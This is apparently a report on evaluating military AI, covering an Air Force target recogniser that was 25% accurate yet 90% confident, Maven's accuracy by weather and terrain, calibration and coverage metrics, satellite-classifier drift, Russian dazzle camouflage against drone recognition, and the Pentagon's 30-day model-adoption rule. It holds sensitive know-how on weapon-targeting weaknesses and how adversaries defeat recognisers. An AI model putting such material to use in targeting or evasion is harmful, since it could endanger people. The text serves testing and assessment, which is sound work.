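Before deployment, an armed force should repeat the swap test on the system its staff will use, with the same instructions, documents and tools. The force should write its own scenarios and keep them secret. The model should write full recommendations, and testers should replace the country names in them with "A" and "B" so that officers' views of the countries do not affect the scores. Two officers should then separately score each recommendation on the fixed scale. If they often disagree about whether a plan amounts to a threat, the scale needs clearer definitions before anyone can use it to measure bias.

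## An Air Force target recogniser outside its training conditions

Testers can score a target recogniser more easily than a model that gives advice in a crisis, because there is a right answer to whether a picture shows a missile. But the score holds only for pictures like the ones in the test. In December 2021 an American general described an experimental recogniser that did well in the conditions it was built for. When the view changed, its accuracy fell to about 25%, while its confidence stayed at about 90%. The cause was distribution shift, and testers could have found the problem with a few dozen pictures from the new angle.

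### What the general described

Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* is the original report. Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, said that the recogniser first received oblique views of a single surface-to-surface missile from one sensor, then nearly overhead views from another sensor used to look for several missiles. It was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time". Simpson was more worried that the recogniser's own estimate of its success rate was 90%, and he blamed the Air Force for supplying the wrong training data. He did not think the service should give up on recognising targets with AI.

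Some news reports about the test contain mistakes. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* wrongly refers to a "90% confidence interval" and a surface-to-air missile. Simpson meant the probability that the software assigned to its own answers, whereas a confidence interval is a range around an estimate, such as 0.8% to 1.2% for a false-alarm rate. Air Force Times says the 25% result occurred in "real conditions", but Defense One describes a test of an experimental program.

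Simpson did not give the number of images, the score from the original angle or the definition of a right answer. If the task had been to say whether each image contained a missile, and half the images did, random guessing would have scored about 50%. The 25% therefore probably measures something else, such as the share of missiles that the recogniser found or the share of its detections that were correct.

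The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles also changed at once, so nobody can tell from his account which change reduced performance the most. Three factors, each with an old and a new setting, give eight combinations, and he described only two. Testing the other six would have shown whether the Air Force needed more overhead pictures, pictures from the second sensor or pictures of missiles in groups.

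### Maven's scores by place and weather

The best-known published figures for a system in service are for Maven, the American targeting platform used before the Minab strike. Maven was 60% accurate at identifying objects and human analysts were 84% accurate in the same evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, according to War on the Rocks. The figures date from 2024, and the article, written after the war with Iran began, calls them the most recent public test data. Maven may have improved a good deal since then, but outsiders cannot check.

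Maven identified fewer than 30% of objects correctly in bad weather or poor visibility, according to Pentagon figures that Bloomberg reported in 2024 and Air Force Times later cited. Fog also limits what human analysts can see, but Air Force Times doesn't give their accuracy in the same conditions.

The 60% average depends on how much bad weather the evaluations included. Suppose a quarter of the images showed bad weather and Maven was right on 30% of those. To average 60%, it must have been right on 70% of the others, since 0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 70% = 60%. In a winter campaign with bad weather four days in five, the same software would be right 38% of the time.

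Location can affect accuracy as much as weather does. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson's book on Maven, reports that models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan dropped to 30% in the Philippines, where people appeared against green jungle instead of yellow dust. The models also performed poorly in Ukrainian snow and on Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. Long after Maven arrived in Ukraine, it still made ten false detections per square kilometre, which would mean 1,000 in a search area of 100 square kilometres.

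Maven's early results varied too. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a report that Maven was about 80% accurate one week into its first combat trials in the Middle East. Around the same time, in Somalia, its algorithms labelled clouds as flying school buses.

People do not always do better. The review also describes an analyst who was watching a video and took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking towards the site of an imminent strike. Maven detected him in less than a second when tested on the same video.

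### Why a new view defeats an image model

Training rewards a model for using anything in the images that predicts the right label. If every missile launcher in the training set appears from the side, the model can rely on the wheels and the long profile of the missile instead of learning the launcher's shape, as the developers intended. An overhead camera may show neither feature. Defense One quotes Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot, who attributes this kind of brittleness to having too many images from one vantage point and too few from others.

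Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of angle on a classifier of handwritten digits. In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, they trained it on 9,000 upright digits and tested it on digits they had rotated.

| Rotation | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0° | 99% |
| 15° | 95% |
| 30° | 75% |
| 45° | 44% |
| 60° | 27% |
| 90° | 17% |

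Random guessing would score about 10%. Moving a camera from the side of a launcher to a point above it could well be harder for a model to handle than rotating a digit, because the move hides some surfaces and reveals others, while rotation leaves every stroke visible.

A model can also learn to recognise the background instead of the object. In a 2024 talk with the same title, Lanus, Lee and Freeman describe a classifier meant to distinguish huskies from wolves that had learned to detect snow, because its training data lacked pictures of huskies in snow and of wolves in towns. They warn that an aircraft detector may likewise learn to recognise the runway, and then miss a parked plane when snow covers the tarmac.

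Texture, the fine pattern of light and dark on a surface, can mislead a model in the same way because it changes with the sensor as well as the object. A launcher 200 pixels long in one sensor's images may be only 50 pixels long in another's, where the details the model relied on blur together.

The model's confidence can stay high through all of this because of the way many classifiers calculate it. The model gives each possible class a score, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. With two classes, "launcher" and "truck", the formula is

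confidence in "launcher" = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*))

where *a* is the score for "launcher" and *b* the score for "truck". Only the difference between the scores matters. Scores of 5.2 and 3.0 give a confidence of 90%, but so do scores of 1.2 and −1.0. A picture that resembles neither class can therefore get the same confidence as a clear picture of a launcher, provided it resembles a launcher slightly more than a truck. Simpson did not explain how his recogniser calculated its confidence, but this is a common way for such errors to arise.

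### Calibration error

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence agrees with how often it is right. About 90 of every 100 answers with 90% confidence should be correct. The simplest measure of calibration error is the gap between average confidence and accuracy, which for Simpson's recogniser was

|0.90 − 0.25| = 0.65

A crew that took the confidence at face value would expect ten mistakes in 100 identifications and get 75.

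This simple gap can miss errors that cancel out. Suppose a model gives half its answers with 90% confidence and half with 50%, and is right 70% of the time in both halves. Its average confidence and its accuracy are both 70%, so the gap is zero, yet the confidence attached to every single answer is off by 20 points. Testers therefore usually sort the answers into bins by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error:

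ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ ÷ *N*) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

Here *N* is the total number of answers, *n*ᵦ is the number in bin *b*, and the other two terms are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. The example below uses 1,000 answers, with invented bins that match Simpson's two percentages.

| Average confidence in bin | Answers | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 700 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
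| 0.80 | 250 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| 0.70 | 50 | 0.38 | 0.32 |

The ECE is 0.7 × 0.72 + 0.25 × 0.52 + 0.05 × 0.32 = 0.65. It equals the simple gap because the model is overconfident in every bin. In the table, the model is most often wrong when its confidence is highest, so an officer who acted only on answers above 90% confidence would have a higher error rate than one who acted on every answer.

A small test can detect an error this large. With 30 independent pictures and an accuracy of 25%, the 95% margin of error is about 16 percentage points, so 90% confidence is clearly far too high. To distinguish 90% accuracy from 85%, however, testers need about 200 answers in a bin. With only ten answers in a bin, a perfectly calibrated model with 90% confidence will get eight or fewer right about a quarter of the time, which can make it look miscalibrated.

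A well-calibrated recogniser can still be inaccurate. A model that is right 25% of the time and reports 25% confidence is perfectly calibrated. A commander would still not want to strike based on its answers, but operators would know from the low confidence scores to check every one.

Developers can often correct overconfidence by dividing all the scores by a constant, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on test pictures, but the constant suits only pictures of that kind. Dividing the scores in the earlier example by two lowers the confidence from 90% to 75%. That may be exactly right for oblique pictures, but if accuracy from overhead is 25%, the gap there is still 0.50. No constant would close that gap in a two-class model, because the predicted class always has a confidence of at least 50%.

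Assessors should therefore report calibration separately for each condition, as they would report false alarms for each group at a checkpoint. If they have no test pictures for a condition, they have no evidence that the recogniser's confidence reflects its accuracy there, and the operator's screen should probably not display it.

### Counting pairs of conditions

*From Reliability to Fit*, an article published by the US Army War College, argues that a vehicle classifier deserves trust if it has proved accurate and consistent under its expected conditions of use, partly because people can in principle check its answers and retrain it. This standard is sensible, but before testing each condition separately, someone has to list the expected conditions and check whether the data include them. Simpson's recogniser may well have met the standard for oblique views of single missiles.

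Combinatorial coverage measures how many of the possible combinations of conditions appear in a set of data. Software testers developed the idea because a few interacting components cause nearly all software failures, so they can find most faults without trying every possible combination of settings. Cody and colleagues define it as

coverage = combinations that appear in the data ÷ all valid combinations

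Testers usually begin with pairs. Suppose they list four factors for a missile recogniser, with three levels each:

- angle: oblique, steep or near-vertical
- background: desert, forest or snow
- light: day, dusk or night
- number of missiles: one, two to five, or more

Four factors with three levels each give 3⁴ = 81 complete combinations. The factors form six pairs, each with 3 × 3 = 9 pairs of levels, such as "near-vertical and snow", for a total of 54 pairs of levels. Each picture contains six of these, so covering them all takes at least 54 ÷ 6 = 9 pictures. *Benchmark Results*, from SigmaZone, a company that sells testing software, confirms that nine well-chosen pictures are enough.

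Counting pairs of conditions reveals gaps that counting each condition separately misses. For example, a data set can contain plenty of huskies and plenty of snow but no huskies in snow.

For a decision to deploy, the comparison that matters most is between the training data and the conditions of expected use:

uncovered share = pairs in expected use but not in training ÷ pairs in expected use

This example is modelled on Simpson's trial. The recogniser's training data include every background and every kind of light, but only oblique views of single missiles. In use, its input images will be near-vertical views of two to five missiles, against the same backgrounds and in the same light.

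| Factors | Possible pairs | In training | In use | In use but not in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle and background | 9 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Angle and light | 9 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Angle and number | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Background and light | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Background and number | 9 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Light and number | 9 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 54 | 22 | 22 | 13 |

The training data cover 22 of the 54 possible pairs, or 41%. Of the 22 pairs expected in use, 13 are missing from training, so the uncovered share is 59%. An assessor could calculate this before any trial, without running the model, from a list of the images and their conditions.

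### Aircraft in two parts of California

Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) introduced this comparison between data sets and tried it on aircraft in overhead images of California. A model trained on images from the south of the state did worse in the north, but one trained on northern images did not do worse in the south. Performance fell where coverage was lower. According to the 2024 talk, the southern images contained 88% of the pairs found in the northern ones, while the northern images contained 98% of the pairs found in the southern ones.

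This is a single comparison between two regions, and a random guess would have had an even chance of picking the harder direction. It does show that a short move within one state can cause trouble, even when nobody is trying to deceive the model.

A separate study suggests how much accuracy a recogniser can lose outside its training conditions. In *Empirically Measuring Transfer Distance for System Design and Operation*, Cody, Adams and Beling (2021) trained an aircraft detector on images from Southern California, of which they had about 20,000. It was right on nearly 98% of new images from Southern California, but on only about 85% of images from Northern California. Its error rate rose from about 2% to about 15%, which they consider enough to count as failure in a military application.

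They also tried another warning sign that does not depend on a list of conditions, the statistical distance between the two sets of images. Southern samples were on average 5.60 apart, while northern and southern samples were 5.97 apart. This was only a faint warning, because the distance rose by less than 7% while errors rose sevenfold. The distance was more informative about individual groups of images, since the northern aircraft that the model missed were about twice as far from the southern aircraft as the ones it recognised.

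Coverage is useful in practice because it identifies which images are missing. *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* (Lanus and Freeman, 2025) describes later work in which researchers retrained a model with a small number of images from the new region. Images chosen to fill gaps in coverage improved its accuracy more than the same number chosen at random.

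Lanus and Freeman also describe a way to find out which conditions belong on the list. Researchers leave one combination of conditions out of the training data, train a new model and compare its results on test images with and without that combination. They repeat this for the other combinations. In satellite images of aircraft, leaving out combinations that involved image resolution, landscape type or hour of day affected both the share of detections that were correct and the share of aircraft found. Season affected only the share found, and this result is weak. Its p-value was 0.038, and even if no condition matters, ten such comparisons have about a 40% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05.

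The satellite's viewing angle from vertical had no significant effect, which seems to contradict Simpson's experience. Perhaps the angle varied less than it does between an oblique and a near-vertical sensor. A factor that has no effect in one task can still matter in another, so each programme has to run the experiment itself. That requires training many models, which a buyer without the training data cannot do.

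### What coverage misses

Coverage measures only the conditions that somebody thought to list. In their digit experiment, Cody and colleagues described each image by four properties: the digit, whether it had a closed loop, how dense its pixels were, and where a second model placed it on a map of similar images. They did not list rotation. When the images were rotated by 90 degrees, 91% of their pairs of property values also appeared in the training data, yet accuracy fell to 17%. If the researchers had listed the angle, every pair that included the new angle would have been missing from the training data.

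The measure still had some value in that experiment. At a rotation of 45 degrees, the classifier was right on 49% of the images whose pairs all appeared in training and 18% of the others. Cody and colleagues present such results as a rebuttal to critics who argued that coverage does not correlate with a model's errors on natural images. They are right that there is some correlation, but 49% is poor accuracy for images that the measure counts as covered.

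The levels can also be too broad. Testers have to divide continuous factors such as angle into ranges. A range from 0 to 45 degrees would have counted as covered once the data contained one upright digit, even though accuracy fell from 99% to 44% within that range.

Tests that cover every pair of conditions can still miss many triples. In the missile example there are 108 triples, such as "near-vertical, snow and night", and the nine pictures that cover all 54 pairs contain only 36 of them. NIST reports that one set of spacecraft-control tests, which engineers designed by conventional methods, covered 94% of pairs and 83% of triples.

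The basic measure also doesn't account for how many pictures show each pair. One picture of a launcher in snow counts as much as a thousand, although a model learns little from one picture. Lanus and Freeman acknowledge this and describe early work on measures that include frequency. In the meantime, assessors can require a minimum number of test pictures for each pair. If they spread 900 pictures evenly over the 81 combinations, each pair will appear in about 100 of them. If the model made no mistakes on those 100, that would put its error rate for the pair below about 3%. A buyer can plan a private test set in the same way.

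### Filling the gaps with synthetic images

Gaps in training data are easier to find than to fill. Defense One points out that developers of driverless cars can photograph more pedestrians, but Chinese and Russian missiles are much harder to photograph from every side. Armed forces also discard useful data. *Point, click, destroy* reports that when Maven's developers wanted to build a submarine detector, they found that the hard drives on the Navy's P-8 patrol aircraft were wiped after every mission. Keeping those recordings was probably the cheapest way to improve the detector.

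The usual substitute is synthetic images, which developers generate by computer or by altering real pictures. A graphics program can show a launcher in snow, at night and from any angle, and label every image correctly. But the program reproduces only what its makers know about the launcher. If they have never seen its roof, they have to guess what it looks like, and the recogniser will learn their guess. It may also learn quirks of the rendering that no real picture contains, such as edges that are too clean.

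Assessors should report coverage with and without synthetic images. In the missile example, "22 of 54 pairs from real pictures, 54 of 54 with synthetic ones" is less misleading than "100% coverage". Assessors should also score the recogniser on real pictures from places absent from the training data. In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for American intelligence agencies, used a suitable design in *Synthesizing Robustness*. It tested an aircraft detector, trained on real and synthetic images, at 75 locations and separated the 30 that appeared in the training data from the 45 that did not.

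If no real pictures exist for some condition, testers may have to use synthetic ones for the test too. They can first check how realistic these are by comparing the recogniser's scores on real and synthetic pictures of a condition where both exist. Suppose it is right on 88% of real oblique pictures and 96% of synthetic ones. The synthetic pictures are evidently easier, so if it scores 90% on synthetic overhead pictures, it will probably do worse on real ones. Subtracting the same eight points gives an estimate of 82%, but this assumes the graphics program is equally realistic from both angles, which nobody can check without real overhead pictures. A score of 30% would be more useful because, although bad graphics might explain it, it would be reason enough to obtain a few dozen real pictures before anyone relied on the recogniser from that angle.

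## Satellite-image classifiers tested on later years

The Air Force recogniser failed because its training data lacked overhead views. A model without such a gap can still lose accuracy after deployment as the world changes. Armed forces rarely publish how their recognisers' accuracy changes over time, so some of the best evidence comes from the Functional Map of the World, a public set of satellite images built for US intelligence research. A classifier trained on images taken up to 2013 was noticeably less accurate on images from 2016 to 2018, and in Africa its accuracy fell by more than half.

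### How the classifier aged

The full set contains more than a million images from over 200 countries. Each shows one of 62 kinds of building or land use, such as a shopping mall or a road bridge. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) used part of it to test how well classifiers work on images taken years after their training data. They trained a classifier on 76,863 images from 2002 to 2013, then tested it on 11,327 other images from those years and 22,108 from 2016 to 2018. The test images showed places that were not in the training data, so the classifier could not label them correctly by memorizing sites.

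| Region | Accuracy, 2002–2013 | Accuracy, 2016–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 59.7% | 53.0% |
| Asia | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| Europe | 58.4% | 55.6% |
| Africa | 69.1% | 32.3% |
| Americas | 61.4% | 55.7% |
| Oceania | 69.9% | 59.1% |

On images from 2017, the last year in the test, overall accuracy was 48.1%.

Africa had the second-highest accuracy on the early images and by far the lowest on the later ones. Testing each region separately in 2013 would have given no warning of this drop. Koh and colleagues report that accuracy in the worst region fell from 58.3% to 32.3%. This understates the drop in Africa, because the worst region was Europe on the early images and Africa on the later ones. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), which uses the same images, also notes that the worst-region score mixes the effects of time and place.

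It is unclear why accuracy fell so far in Africa. Africa had few training images, but so did Oceania, where accuracy remained highest. Koh and colleagues suggest that Africa may have changed more over the period. They also note that images from Africa show more single homes and fewer recreational facilities than those from elsewhere, but this regional difference alone cannot explain a fall over time.

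To check whether the later images were harder to classify, Koh and colleagues trained another classifier on the same number of images, half of them from 2013 to 2018. It scored 57.4% on the later images and 48.6% in its worst region, and it lost less than a percentage point on the early ones. Newer training data therefore recovered about two-thirds of the average loss. Accuracy declined gradually, so a new satellite sensor that came into service in 2014 does not seem to explain the loss either.

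### Results since 2025

That classifier is now an old design, and newer training methods have raised accuracy but done little to reduce its decline on later images. In *Chaos Is a LADDER*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a separate classifier for each year and used unlabelled new images to decide which years' classifiers to rely on. Their method was right on 50.2% of the later images, compared with 46.7% for ordinary training. But it also did better on the early images, so its accuracy still fell by 8.9 points, compared with 9.1 for ordinary training. It scored only 31.5% in the worst region.

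Jiang and colleagues used a standard network from the mid-2010s, so their results are weak evidence about the best current models. *StarFT* (2025) starts from general-purpose models that can classify images without special training, and reports better accuracy both inside and outside the training conditions. The accuracy of the large models released in 2026 may decline more slowly, but their training data also end on some date, so a buyer still needs to measure the decline.

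### Three causes and their remedies

Novak's three kinds of shift can all develop after deployment, and each needs a different response.

The input images change when leaves fall, an army repaints its vehicles or a new camera replaces an old one. The recogniser then needs training images that show the new appearance.

The frequency of targets changes when, for example, an army mobilises and tanks become common on a road where they were rare. Suppose a classifier correctly identifies 95% of lorries and 75% of tanks. If 5% of the vehicles are tanks and the rest are lorries, its overall accuracy is 94%. If half are tanks, its accuracy falls to 85%, even though it is no worse at recognising either vehicle. Developers may be able to recover some of the loss without new pictures by lowering the score the classifier requires to report a tank.

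The correct label for an object can also change while its appearance stays the same. If an army captures fifty enemy tanks and sends them into battle under its own flag, a classifier that learned to label that type of tank "enemy" may now be wrong. Developers have to find a feature that distinguishes the captured tanks from the enemy's, such as a marking, and correct or remove the old training examples that would now cause errors.

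### Striped lorries and retraining in Ukraine

In war, some of the change is deliberate. *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, 2026) describes Russian military vehicles that appeared in June 2026 with vivid stripes meant to confuse the image recognition on Ukrainian drones. Todd Humphreys of the laboratory told RFE/RL that a classifier would need retraining on thousands of images of striped vehicles, and that the Russians could then change the pattern. They may already have begun to, since a lorry later appeared with black-and-white swirls.

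Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how well the stripes work. A report cited by UNITED24 Media says they would not affect thermal sensors. Brave1, a Ukrainian defence innovation programme, says a human authorises every strike, and Humphreys thinks a human can easily see through the disguise. The stripes may still help if they stop the software from drawing the operator's attention to a lorry.

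It is also unclear how often Ukraine retrains its drones' recognition models. Brave1 told RFE/RL only that it was "continuously adapting". CSIS's March 2025 report, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, says that such models need continuous updates with real combat data, and that Ukrainian developers favour small models partly because they can retrain them quickly. The report's clearest figure is for Zvook, a network of microphones that identifies drones and missiles by their noise, which needs about a week to record enough examples of a new type of drone. Zvook's developers can then update every station remotely.

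Ukraine has an unusually good supply of material for retraining, which a country at peace lacks. Jacobsen, in an interview with the military analyst Samuel Bendett, puts Ukraine's frontline footage at an estimated two million hours, and CSIS reports that volunteers and companies have helped the defence ministry label its data.

Retraining can also do harm. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's military academy told RFE/RL that a detector trained on military buses should not start to detect school buses. A model that learns to accept lorries of any colour may similarly begin to flag civilian lorries, which use the same roads. Testers should measure false alarms on civilian vehicles after every retraining.

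### Estimating drift before deployment

Testers can estimate how fast a model will decline by pretending that it is already some time in the past. This is called backtesting.

1. They sort labelled images by date and choose a past cut-off.
2. They train the model only on images from before the cut-off.
3. They test it on unused images from the training period, which gives the starting accuracy, and then on each later month or year separately.
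4. They fit a line to the results to find the rate of decline.
5. They repeat this with other cut-off dates, because one period may have been unusually calm.

The mix of places and sensors should stay as similar as possible from one period to the next, or testers may mistake a difference between places for an effect of time. *OT on the Map* (2026) compares places instead, so it limits its satellite images to 2016 and 2017 to reduce the effect of time.

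If the starting accuracy is *A*₀, the lowest acceptable accuracy is *F* and the model loses *d* points a month, the time until it reaches the floor is

*t* = (*A*₀ − *F*) ÷ *d*

If a recogniser starts at 90% and loses 1.5 points a month, it reaches a floor of 85% after (90 − 85) ÷ 1.5, or about 3.3 months.

The retest date should be earlier than that, because the rate of decline is uncertain. Suppose the testers had 400 labelled images for the starting month and for each of the next six. The 95% margin on the fitted rate would be about 0.65 points a month, so the true rate could be between 0.85 and 2.15 points a month. Even if the starting accuracy is exactly 90%, the recogniser could reach the floor in 2.3 to 5.9 months. A cautious programme would retest after two months. If collecting and labelling new images takes six weeks, it should start that work two weeks after deployment.

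A straight-line projection of accuracy loss can also be wrong. Koh and colleagues tested their classifier on another set of images, from 2013 to 2016, and its average accuracy was only 1.7 points lower than on comparable images from the training period. At that rate, roughly 1.1 points a year, accuracy would have fallen by about 5 points by 2017, but it fell by 11.6. The 1.7 figure may slightly understate the loss, since they had used the 2013–2016 images to choose the model's settings.

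The regional results were a better warning. On the same images, accuracy in the worst region had already fallen to 48.9%, from 59.2% in the training period. Testers should therefore fit a separate line for each region and base the retest date on the line that will reach the floor first.

### Monitoring without labels

After deployment, the new images arrive without right answers attached. Operators can still compare them with the training images. A simple measure is to sort both sets into categories and calculate

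*D* = ½ Σ |*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ|

where *p*ᵢ is the share of training images in category *i* and *q*ᵢ is the share of recent ones. Suppose 60% of the training images show green fields, 30% bare earth and 10% snow, while last month's shares were 10%, 40% and 50%. Then *D* = ½ × (0.5 + 0.1 + 0.4) = 0.5, which means that half of the images would have to change category to restore the original mix. Operators can do the same with brightness, image size or the model's own answers.

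This kind of monitoring is quick and cheap, but it measures change rather than error. Snow may not reduce the accuracy of a recogniser trained on many snowy images. A sudden rise in the share of images labelled "tank" could mean that the model is failing or that the enemy is attacking. Monitoring would miss the captured tanks if tanks of that type were already common in the army's images, because the new images would look the same as before.

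*Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate accuracy on new images without labelling them. The method uses labelled images from the original conditions to learn how signals such as the model's confidence relate to whether its answers are correct. It then estimates the probability that each answer on the new images is correct, and compares the average with the same estimate for the original test images. The test assumes that accuracy has fallen by more than an agreed margin unless the data show otherwise. If there are too few images to tell, the result is "inconclusive", which is safer than a pass.

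Pouget and colleagues report that their method detected every loss of accuracy greater than 3% on the satellite images. But the method works only if the relationship between confidence and accuracy still holds on the new images, and they acknowledge that nobody can guarantee this without assumptions about how the images have changed. A monitor that relied on the Air Force recogniser's confidence would probably have missed its failure.

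### Monitoring with labels

To be sure that accuracy has fallen, someone has to establish the right answers for a sample of recent cases. Suppose testers want to detect a fall from 90% to 85%. They accept a 5% chance of a false warning when accuracy is still 90%, and want an 80% chance of a warning when it has fallen to 85%. The number of cases they need is

*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) ÷ (0.90 − 0.85)]² ≈ 252

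The multipliers 1.645 and 0.842 correspond to the 5% and the 80%. Testers would check about 250 cases and issue a warning if the model was right on 217 or fewer.

Detecting smaller falls takes far more labels, about 1,470 for a drop from 90% to 88%. Detecting a five-point fall in each of the five regions in the satellite test would take about 1,250 labels. Monthly checks would also raise the chance of at least one false warning in a year to 46%.

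The labels also take time to arrive. If a unit can confirm ten cases a week, it will need 25 weeks to collect 250. A recogniser that loses 1.5 points a month will have fallen to about 81% by then, well below the floor. Using only the latest 50 cases would give a faster answer, but it would miss a fall to 85% more than half the time.

### Where labels come from in combat

The most obvious source of labels is the aftermath of strikes, but it covers only vehicles that the model flagged. A second drone can film the wreck, or troops can inspect it if they capture the area, to check whether the vehicle was a real target. Nobody strikes the vehicles the model missed, so its miss rate could double without changing these results.

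Analysts can find what the model missed by checking a random sample of all the footage, including parts where the model reported nothing. In Ukraine, according to CSIS, several operators can watch the same live drone video and jointly log the tanks, destroyed vehicles and artillery strikes they see. Their log could provide labels for this check as a by-product, but it should not be the only source, because camouflage that deceives the model may also deceive the operators. The operators should also label the footage before they see the model's answers.

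Random sampling takes a lot of work when targets are rare. If one image in 1,000 shows a launcher, analysts would have to look through about 250,000 images to find 250 launchers. An army can avoid this by parking captured or replica vehicles behind its own lines and flying drones over them every week. It knows where each vehicle is, so it can calculate the miss rate the same day. It has to repaint the vehicles whenever the enemy repaints its own, or the test will measure how well the recogniser finds vehicles with the old paint.

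### Why past change can mislead

Backtesting assumes that conditions will keep changing roughly as they did in the past. That may be reasonable for towns that grow a little every year, but war can bring sudden changes with no precedent in the earlier data. In 2022 a team of Ukrainian volunteers, later part of the defence ministry, trained its first models on footage from fixed cameras along main roads. When Russian forces withdrew from northern Ukraine, their vehicles stopped moving freely in most areas, and the cameras and models became less useful. The team turned to drone footage, in which vehicles appeared at different angles and sizes. A backtest on the roadside footage could not have predicted this change.

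An enemy's countermeasures are even harder to predict from old data, because they are often a response to the system itself. The Russians had little reason to paint stripes on lorries until drones began using image recognition to target them. Footage from before a recogniser enters service contains no reaction to it, so a backtest will probably underestimate how much its performance will decline, especially if it works well enough for the enemy to try to defeat it.

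Testers can partly make up for this by having a team act as the enemy in a trial. They give the team paint, nets and a week to fool the recogniser, then measure how much accuracy falls and how long the developers take to restore it. The Ukrainian team did something similar by including pictures of tanks in different colours, hidden in bushes and under anti-drone nets, in its separate validation set.

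The time needed for retraining can matter as much as the initial loss. Suppose a recogniser is 90% accurate on patterns it has learned and 50% on new ones, and the enemy changes its paint every 21 days. If retraining takes 14 days, the average accuracy is

(14 × 50% + 7 × 90%) ÷ 21 ≈ 63%

If the update takes four days, the recogniser's average accuracy is about 82%. If it takes more than 21 days, the recogniser never catches up, and its accuracy stays at 50%. Assessors should therefore time the whole update before deployment, from the first picture of the new paint until the last drone has the new model.

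## The Pentagon's 30-day rule for new AI models

Replacing a system's model can also change its performance, even when the conditions of use stay the same. A staff officer may paste the same document into the same chat window on Monday and Tuesday and get answers from two different models. Since January 2026, the Pentagon has wanted to be able to switch to a new model within 30 days of its public release. The new model will usually be better on average, but it may fail at tasks the old one did well, and the Pentagon has few people who could identify those tasks.

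### The strategy and the memorandum

In its AI strategy of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, told its Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange a delivery schedule with vendors that "enables" the department to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release. This will be a primary criterion in future purchases. The department must be able to deploy each model within 30 days but does not have to do so, although War on the Rocks describes the rule as a requirement to adopt the models. The difference may be small in practice, because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in the strategy that the department cannot work with models that are "months or years old", and the department's seven showcase AI projects must report monthly on how fast they deploy.

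Hegseth also listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" that slow fielding. He set up a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in statute. The board therefore cannot waive the operational and live-fire tests that Congress requires. But Congress wrote those laws for weapon programmes. Most of the rules for testing a general-purpose chatbot probably come from the department itself, so the board could waive them.

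President Trump extended the policy to the intelligence agencies on 5 June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) tells agencies to make the most advanced models available "without delay" and to ensure through testing that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust and controllable. War on the Rocks attributes a one-month limit to this memorandum too, but the published text does not contain one. The 30-day target comes from the January strategy and does not appear to have changed since.

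The memorandum gave the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing AI. The methods do not appear to be public, and the memorandum calls for publication only "where appropriate". War on the Rocks objects that Trump did not make an office responsible for assurance or direct any funding to it.

### The case for speed

Hegseth argues that military AI is a race in which "speed wins", and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". New models are "smarter and more robust", so an office that keeps an old one accepts avoidable errors. For example, if staff give a model 10,000 tasks a month and a new one would succeed two percentage points more often, each month of delay results in 200 more failures. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*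 reports that Hegseth, in a speech, called barriers to testing and data sharing "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

The White House adds that rivals are already deploying military AI with little regard for human oversight. Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for the board, promised that the department would match the speed of the American AI industry, according to GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The strategy also relies on operators to find faults in new AI by trying it out. They are supposed to report back within days, so that developers can update it "faster than the enemy can adapt".

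Some of the best evidence for this case comes from a critic, War on the Rocks, which calls the removal of non-statutory barriers long overdue. It reports that certifying a system as secure enough for a government network can take 12 to 18 months. Vendors release new models every few months, so a model could be several generations old by the time it enters service.

The argument that use reveals faults is weaker, because it works only for faults that users notice, such as a Starlink terminal that shuts down in the heat. If a model leaves one battalion out of a well-written summary of forty pages, the officer who asked for the summary has probably not read the forty pages and will not notice the omission or report it.

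### Who would check a new model

War on the Rocks reports that the Pentagon relies on benchmark results from vendors, and calls this a "rent-a-bench" model. A vendor can choose which tests to publish, and those tests may have little in common with a military staff's work. The choice of tests matters because reliability varies so much between tasks and models. On the HalluLens benchmark, models made up answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. Newer models may well do better, but a buyer can't tell from a vendor's coding score how often a model will invent a unit's location.

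The workload is also growing. On 1 May the department went from one to eight authorised vendors of frontier models on its most highly classified networks. If each vendor releases a new model every three months, testers will have to test 32 models a year, or one every 11 days.

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation independently judges the Pentagon's field tests. Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals over weapons that failed. In May 2025 Hegseth cut its staff to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel, and gave officials seven days to issue the dismissal notices. He wrote in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) that an internal review had found redundant functions that the law did not require, and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

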